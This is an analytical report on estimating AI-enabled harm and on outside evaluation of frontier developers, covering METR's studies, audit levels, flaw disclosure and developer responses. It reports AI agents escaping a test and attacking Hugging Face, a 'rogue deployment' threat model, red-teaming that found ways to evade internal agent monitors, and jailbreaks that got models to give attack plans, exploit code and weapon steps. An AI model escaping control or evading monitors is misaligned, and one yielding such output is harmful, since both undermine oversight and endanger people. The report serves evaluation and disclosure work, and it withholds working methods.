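The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again. Even so, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

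The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For all nine scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence officer. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

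A computer then drew a value for every link from one expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. The simulated experts' answers for the ransomware scenario gave these totals:

| AI available to attackers | Low end (5%) | Most likely | High end (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| An AI that solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

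The high end of the first row is about 200 times the low end. The most likely figure nearly doubles from one row to the next, but the ranges overlap so much that this is only weak evidence of how much harm more capable AI would add. The $103 million figure can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline, because the researchers calculated the baseline by multiplying single best guesses.

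AI at the 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers suspect that these two decreases are partly an error of method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so lost some of its high values. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful, but they also need checking, because the simulated experts were too cautious in the one case with a human check.

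### A worked estimate

A ministry can make a rougher estimate with a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 200 attempts a year at one kind of attack on local councils, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. After a new model appears, the ministry thinks, based on misuse reports and its own tests, that attempts could rise to between 220 and 400 a year, and the success rate to between 5.5% and 12%.

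| | Baseline | With the model, low | With the model, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 220 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5.5% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $24 million | $96 million |

To see which input affects the estimate more, the ministry can hold one at the middle of its range and vary the other. With 310 attempts, raising the success rate from 5.5% to 12% raises the estimated harm from $34 million to $74 million. With a success rate of 8.75%, raising the number of attempts from 220 to 400 raises it from $39 million to $70 million. The success rate has a somewhat larger effect, so if the ministry can fund only one further study, it should test the model against a realistic copy of a council's network.

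The harm that the model adds is much less certain than the total harm. Subtracting the $20 million baseline from the total leaves between $4 million and $76 million, so the high estimate is 19 times the low one, compared with four times for the total. A minister deciding whether to restrict the model should see the range for added harm.

The extremes also assume that both inputs are low together or high together. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the inputs are unrelated, the 90% range for the total narrows to roughly $30 million to $79 million. But the inputs are probably related, because a tool that makes attacks succeed more often will attract more attackers. In that case, the wider range is safer to report.

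### The case against such numbers

A figure like $102 million is less certain than it looks, and people will quote it without its range. The baseline count of ten ransomware groups, for instance, began with an assumed 700 partners of ransomware gangs. The researchers cut this to 200 groups of the right size, then to the 40% that attack mid-sized companies, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws. The last two shares come from published statistics, but the rest is largely guesswork. Rounding the result and always printing the range help, though some people will still leave the range out.

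Rare disasters are harder to estimate. In the worked example, suppose that one successful attack in 1,000 costs $2 billion and the others $2 million each. The average damage doubles to about $4 million. But at ten successes a year, such a disaster would happen about once a century, so there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain none. In that case, an assessor who averaged the recorded losses would put the harm at half its true level. Large losses do happen, and one attack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million directly, according to an Associated Press story in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Murray and colleagues accept that their method handles such extremes poorly, and suggest that officials may prefer to use the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

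Attackers and defenders also adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal data and encrypt files but now increasingly just steals data, so a model of encryption attacks would miss much of what the group does. Murray and colleagues left out how defenders respond. If councils used the same AI to fix their weaknesses and kept the success rate at 5%, 400 attempts would cause $40 million of harm instead of $96 million. An attack that nobody makes today also has a baseline of zero, so multiplying that baseline by AI's effect will always give an estimate of zero.

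People who decide whether to release a model or pay for a defence already make assumptions about the harm, and nobody can correct those assumptions unless they are stated. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing their estimates will let experts find where they disagree, and their paper contains an example. They estimate from past cases that each member of a group carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a group of ten. But their baseline uses 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate, which gives only about 13. Using 35 would raise the baseline from $102 million to about $280 million. It would also imply that victims pay about $1.6 billion in ransoms a year, twice the recorded total, so 13 is probably closer to the truth. Readers can find and weigh this inconsistency because the paper gives numbers instead of calling the risk "moderate".

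This reply justifies writing the numbers down and using them to find the weakest steps in the estimate, but not setting a legal limit on expected harm, because with a 200-fold range a developer could defend almost any answer.

### Grading evidence in words

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes the evidence mainly in words. Representatives of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU advised the experts who wrote it, but the experts had full discretion over the content. According to an Australian government summary, they found "increasing evidence" of real-world harm from malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects such as those on jobs. They set out several possible paths for AI to 2030, including a slowdown or plateau, and recommend no particular policies. They also describe an "evidence dilemma". As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains, governments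 can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little has its own risks.

Describing harm in words rather than numbers suits a subject with so few good measurements. Commenting on the report's release, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that risk management still has "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps" (PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). But a phrase like "increasing evidence" describes how the evidence is changing, not how large the harm is, so one minister could picture a dozen cases and another a hundred thousand.

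A fixed scale removes some of this vagueness. In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of cyber intrusions up to 2027, as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80% to 90%, so others can later score the forecast. But "increase" is still vague, because a rise of 1% would make the forecast correct.

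The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, rates how probable a finding is separately from how good the evidence for it is, and an assessor of AI can do the same. An assessment of the Japanese figures might read: "Reported breaches rose steeply in October 2026 (high confidence). The number of separate attacks probably rose too, by an unknown amount (medium confidence). AI may have caused much of the rise (low confidence), but the counts do not record whether it was used."

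## What access to the developer adds

Better public records would reduce some of the uncertainty in a harm estimate, but they would reveal nothing about models that a company keeps to itself. An assessor needs the company's permission to learn about those, and it usually comes with conditions. In 2026, people studied how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, both from outside the company and from inside it. Those studies provide the best evidence of what access adds.

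### What a published card could show

Anthropic's April 2026 safety document for Claude Mythos Preview included scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much the estimated speed-up depended on where the trend line bends. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

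The higher figure depends largely on one jump of about eight points between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. An outsider could see the jump but could not tell whether Anthropic had made one unusually good model or had started to improve its models faster.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had claimed in its August risk report that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as before, and invited METR to examine that claim. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews.

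According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces, Anthropic shared internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, the amount of code its staff produced and its spending on AI agents. It refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and what staff told it.

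METR found that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The speed-up in the published card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. These models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* To compare them with released models, METR could use the date each became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

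Since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, the unreleased models did not change the estimate much. They were more useful for deciding between a single jump and a lasting change. Three later models on the steeper line make it hard to argue that Mythos was one step up and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. As Zvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

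The size of the speed-up remained uncertain even with access. METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Most of the METR team settled on "around twice", but said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

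### What was causing the speed-up?

Benchmark scores alone can't explain why models are improving faster. With Anthropic's records, METR could rule out one obvious cause. It was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to:

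1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the old rate

This 1.7 covers only AI's contribution, unlike the 1.7 in the Haiku card, which covers every cause. If the total speed-up were 1.3, AI's part would bring the pace to about 1.24 times the old rate, and if the total were 3, AI's part would bring it to 2.6 times. The 80% estimate of AI's share is also much less certain than the finding about compute. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about that share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

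Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster AI made them. The average answer for the best internal model in October was about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work is different from speeding up the company.

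Suppose the poll was right, and that AI made tasks that used to fill a share *f* of the working time 12 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. The overall speed-up would be:

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ 12)

If *f* is 55%, the answer is about 2. A researcher can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still wait a week for the training run. The poll and METR's estimate could therefore both be accurate, though staff may also have exaggerated, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

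Outsiders had already questioned an earlier poll of this kind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what a reported fourfold gain meant. Read literally, it meant that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all their AI tools but did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. The post judged that very unlikely. Outsiders could see the problem with the question without access to the company, but only the company or an assessor it invited could ask the staff a better one.

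### The same risk report in two versions

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August risk report, which allows a more direct comparison between what insiders and outsiders knew. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

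METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story on Scripps News.

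Nobody can measure research speed well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public version was misleading because it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. This mattered for safety because Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal, and to start monitoring all AI development inside the company, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. A reader of the public version would reasonably have thought that this point was further away, and testing released models could not have corrected that impression.

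### What readers could not check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but could not publish the material itself. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

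Some of the assessment's conclusions require more trust than others. Anthropic had already published some of the scores behind the 1.9, and outsiders could repeat part of that analysis. If Anthropic releases the later models, others can test those too. The conclusion about bottlenecks is much harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. An assessor who cites the conclusion should mention both the redaction and METR's lack of confidence.

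Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. That is a fair reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding a summary figure, such as how much a bottleneck might slow progress, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to copy Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were of each kind.

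Congress could get around the problem by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full report, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Zvi supports. Legislators could then read the evidence without it becoming public, though they would need technical advisers to understand it.

### Testing inside four developers

Earlier in the year, METR had tried to examine several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents working inside a company operate without its permission and beyond its control, focusing on agents that might cause harm intentionally.

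METR had more access to the models in this study than in its later study of Anthropic. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* records that the four companies let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared non-public evidence about how they kept their agents under control. METR grouped its six main findings by whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

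Public evidence is more useful for assessing means and motive than opportunity. Outsiders can test released models for hacking skill, which is part of the means, although an internal model may be more capable. Tests in which released models misbehave can provide evidence about motive, but a model's unedited reasoning gives better clues to why it misbehaved. Opportunity depends on what permissions agents have inside the company and whether anyone would notice if they misused them. Public evidence could not have supported a conclusion about opportunity unless something had already gone wrong.

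A reader of a system card could learn that a company monitors its agents, but an expert with inside access can test whether the monitoring can be evaded. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood Research employee, which also found weaknesses in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes.

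The pilot's readers were also in a better position than readers of the November study. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot's main limit was that it covered only one month, and the models and monitoring systems have changed since. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face four months after the period ended.

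### Levels of access and levels of assurance

"External evaluation" can mean a few days with a chatbot or months with a company's records. Two proposals from January 2026 try to clarify these differences. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, and evaluators also report how much time they had.

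| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A failure proves that a problem exists, but a low score can't rule out an ability hidden by refusals or weak elicitation |
| AL2 | Partial access beyond inputs and outputs ("grey-box"), and substantial information | The evaluator can rule out some innocent explanations of a low score, such as a filter that blocked the answers |
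| AL3 | Access to the model's internal workings ("white-box") and comprehensive information | The strongest case that an ability is absent, because the evaluator can retrain the model and look inside it |

Even AL3 does not prove that a model is safe. An evaluator may lack the time to use the access, and current methods for studying a model's internal workings can miss things.

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades the audit instead, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time. It can catch mistakes and unsupported claims, but it depends heavily on the company's honesty. At AAL-4, the auditor checks continuously, and the audit is designed to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AAL-2 and AAL-3 rely progressively less on the company's word, so they can rule out more of the ways selective information might mislead an auditor.

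METR's study of Anthropic shows why both scales are needed. METR had extraordinary access to information but never used the newest models, so no single access level describes the study well. Its deep access also didn't provide high assurance, because METR worked for 11 weeks with data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could turn down requests. METR could discover that a public report was too reassuring, but it could not have ruled out that someone had withheld a damaging file. Nothing suggests that anyone did. An assessor quoting an inside study should report what the evaluator saw and how much of it they could verify independently.

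### What access costs

Invited evaluators often get little time. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, says that 20 are often necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a serious weakness that takes a skilled team ten working days to find on average, and that the team is equally likely to find it on any day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then about:

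1 − e^(−*t* ÷ 10)

That gives a 33% chance of finding the weakness in four days and an 86% chance in 20. If the team initially thought such a weakness was 50% likely, finding nothing in four days would lower its estimate only to 40%, while finding nothing in 20 days would lower it to 12%. Four days may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but a clean result from such a short test shouldn't reassure anyone much. SecureBio's disclosure is therefore valuable, because a reader who knew only that an outside expert had tested the model might assume the longer period.

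Developers usually control some of what their evaluators publish, and METR's terms in 2026 varied.

| METR's work | What it saw | The company's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence from four companies | To approve each disclosure of non-public evidence, without editorial control |
| October review of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment | The internal version of the report | To redact anything or veto the whole review |
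| November study of acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | To redact non-public information |

The formal terms were a poor guide to what the public got to see. Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion. Anthropic had narrower rights over the November study but cut most of the best evidence. That study was about Anthropic's research methods, which are worth more to competitors. But a right to veto can influence a review even if it is never used, because the evaluators know about it while they are writing.

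A company can also narrow the scope of an outside review. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Knowing the split would help outsiders judge whether safety work is keeping up with work on capabilities.

METR depends less on AI companies for money than many evaluators do. Donations fund it, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and it took no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic did supply free tokens, and METR states that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens. METR depends on the companies mainly for access. It admits that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

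Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. This was sensible, but it can't remove the broader incentive for evaluators who may want to work for these companies one day.

A large professional firm has more staff and is less likely to depend on one developer for its survival, but it may have other business with the developer to protect. If Accenture audited Anthropic, for example, a harsh finding could put the other business it does with Anthropic at risk, whereas METR would mainly risk losing its access. Readers of such an audit should check how much the firm earns from the developer in total, because the audit fee could be the smaller part.

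### Whom to rely on

Casper and colleagues make the most thorough case against relying on black-box tests. A model that behaves well in a million conversations may still behave badly in the next one, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With access to the weights, testers can search for failures much more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and study how it reaches its answers. Training records and internal test results help them decide where to look. These are good reasons not to accept a strong safety claim based on black-box tests alone. Black-box tests are still useful, because a single reproducible failure disproves a claim that the model never fails.

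Those who prefer assessors with no ties to the developer worry that an invited evaluator may see everything and still soften the wording, drop a question or accept a redaction that hides the main point. A journalist or university team that tests a public product needs nobody's approval to publish, and others can repeat the test. An outsider using a published card arrived at a figure of 1.86 for Anthropic's research speed seven months before METR published 1.9. But the outsider had no good reason to prefer 1.86 to 4.28, and couldn't investigate the causes.

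Developers object that giving more people access creates more ways for secrets to leak. The objection has some merit. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Stolen model weights would be a far more serious loss, because no one could take them back. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the developer's premises or computers, where the developer can watch for copying but can also watch the evaluators.

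Access also takes up developers' time. METR believed that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most were the company's best-informed people on measuring AI's effect on research, and both spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for METR. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can spare that time for one evaluator, so the demand on staff isn't a good reason to give a single evaluator only four days. It could become a burden if ten evaluators asked for the same interviews, which is a reason for them to share the work.

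Outsiders without ties to the developer can test released products and challenge published claims, so invited evaluators can concentrate on the internal models, monitoring and unpublished evidence that only they can see. When the two groups disagree about something both can test, the published and repeatable result should usually count for more.

Support for regular inside access grew in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. McCandlish later said METR's study was separate from this plan and had begun well before it. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had also started under the old arrangements, expected different terms for future work.

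At their meeting with President Trump that month, six companies signed a voluntary pledge to take safety steps that include using outside auditors. The pledge is not legally binding, unlike the Illinois law that will require yearly audits from 2028. When the first audit under the pledge is published, its terms will be worth reading before its verdict: who chose the auditor, how long the work lasted, which requests the company refused, and whether the company could remove findings.

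## How to report a finding and whether developers act on it

An outside assessor who finds a problem has to decide what to publish, whom to tell first and how long to wait. These decisions depend mainly on whether someone could use the finding to do harm. A ministry that learns its AI agent deletes other teams' files can warn everyone immediately. But if it finds a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a chemical weapon, publishing the method would help attackers before the developer could block it.

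### Writing up the result

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as extra evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, so the write-up should begin with the claim. For example, the ministry might write (the numbers here are invented): "In 300 clean-up jobs between 2 and 6 November 2026, version X of the agent wrongly deleted another team's file in six (2%; 95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%). All the files were fake. We used the default instructions, and others might give a different rate." The limits belong next to the claim because, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, it is very hard to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

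The write-up should also identify the exact model version tested. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, since laws differ by location. Of these details, most of the reporting forms collect only the model's name.

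The team should release its tasks, scoring rules and results unless they would help an attacker. It should also disclose who paid for the work and who supplied access, because external evaluators aren't always independent. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers had done 68% of them in-house and had funded some of the outside evaluators.

The team should send the developer a draft before publication, set a deadline for a reply, and print the reply without giving the company a veto. It should also say when it will publish an update, for example after three months or when the developer replaces the tested version, whichever comes first.

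The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did much of this in a report it released on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. They randomly assigned two platforms to a bomb scenario and the other two to an electrical grid scenario, and got past each platform's safeguards in under 12 hours. GAO withheld the prompts and methods and did not name the platforms in its detailed findings. All four companies replied in writing. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that the results could not support a ranking.

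OpenAI's reply raised the harder question of where the details in the attack plans had come from. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, so the test shows that the safeguards failed but not how much the models added. The results were about six months old when they became public.

### Whom to tell, and how long to wait

Security researchers have long practised coordinated disclosure. They tell the company about a flaw privately, give it a limited time to make a fix, and then publish. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports to the affected companies and arranged the timing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the traditional wait as a few months, during which researchers could still warn other affected parties privately.

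Longpre and colleagues begin their reporting form by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers also help an assessor decide how to proceed. If nobody could misuse the flaw, there is little reason to delay warning users. If somebody could, the assessor should tell the developer first and include the planned publication date in that first message. If people are already being hurt, the assessor should wait less time before publishing and may also need to tell the authorities. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when it is evidence, so the assessor should go to the proper authority and not attach the images to any report.

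When the deadline comes, the assessor can publish which models were affected, how serious the flaw was, how many attempts it took to trigger it, and whether the developer has fixed it. The full prompts and harmful answers should stay private. For open-weight models, a working method may never be safe to publish, because a fix can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

A trick that works on one model often works on others, but the finder usually has to notify each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. Reporting forms range from seven fields to 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

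The order in which a researcher notifies developers also matters, because some accept reports only under a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second developer about the same flaw. Anyone who has found a flaw in several models should therefore read the terms before reporting it to any developer, and notify all the developers at the same time if possible.

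### From the 2025 proposals to what developers accept

By 2025, researchers including Longpre had proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI, with common practices and legal protection for good-faith testers, that would cover safety problems as well as security holes. FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, puts part of this into practice. Someone reporting a flaw fills in one form, with six required fields, and chooses who should receive the report. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it.

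Developers' own channels have changed less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026:

| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | A programme open to anyone | Unpaid, but no NDA. Reporters may publish once they have coordinated the timing, and may tell other developers |
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | A bounty programme for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
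| OpenAI, for the same weapons | A bounty programme for accepted applicants | The NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No promised response |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its security programme excludes jailbreaks |

The table's row for Google is slightly too negative, because Longpre and colleagues found that Google's security programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

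In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained step by step how to build a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have been disorganised, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it might have avoided replying because a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue.

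NDAs guard against a careless reporter exposing a flaw before the developer fixes it. That justifies silence only until the fix, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms afterward.

### The Belfer Center's count

The largest attempt to check whether developers act on outside findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings:

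| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Results that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had defined in advance | 179 |
| Significant results without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

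A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. Twenty-five of the significant findings had a response that met these criteria, and the other 86% did not.

The researchers also documented policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 findings (19%) in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

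### How far to trust the 86%

This count may miss some fixes, because a company can fix a problem without announcing it. A developer that quietly retrains a model after reading an evaluator's report counts as silent, and so does one that announces a new filter without mentioning who exposed the need for it. The share of findings without a real fix would fall below half only if companies had secretly fixed at least 65 of the 154 (42%), which outsiders can't rule out.

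The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding to findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than "companies ignore 86% of findings", and it holds even if developers fix some problems secretly. A secret fix protects users, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model still can't tell if the problem remains.

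Some of the 154 findings without a response may not have deserved one yet, or at all. Companies had only a few months to respond to findings from summer 2026, and doing nothing may be reasonable if the model has been retired. Excluding 40 of the 154 for such reasons would still leave 114 of 139 findings (82%) without a response.

Deciding what is "significant" or "proportionate" takes judgment. Using developers' own frameworks to identify hazards makes those judgments harder for companies to dismiss. Stephen Casper, one of the four researchers, also led the 2024 paper against relying on black-box audits. His existing view on the subject is a reason to check disputed cases individually.

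The sample is a bigger problem. Findings that researchers submit under an NDA seldom appear in public reports, and companies may well fix those more often because they asked for them. One report can also contain several findings about the same model, so the 154 missing responses may not reflect 154 separate decisions not to act. The figure is most defensible as a measure of how rarely the public can trace an outside finding to a fix. It covers only the period before the companies' September 2026 pledge.

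### From finding to fix: Fable 5

Outsiders can trace one finding by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. The Amazon researchers found a way of prompting the model that got past the filters. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

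Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government's testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

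This response appears to meet the Belfer Center's definition, because Anthropic described a specific change and credited the finding. But Amazon is not a typical outsider, since it sells access to Anthropic's models and works with the company on cyber defence. The public also cannot verify the 99% figure, because the technique is being withheld to keep attackers from trying variations on it.

Anthropic afterwards published a draft scale for grading such jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. Judges may raise the calculated grade but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets CJS-0. If Anthropic's comparison with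 weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would probably get that grade.

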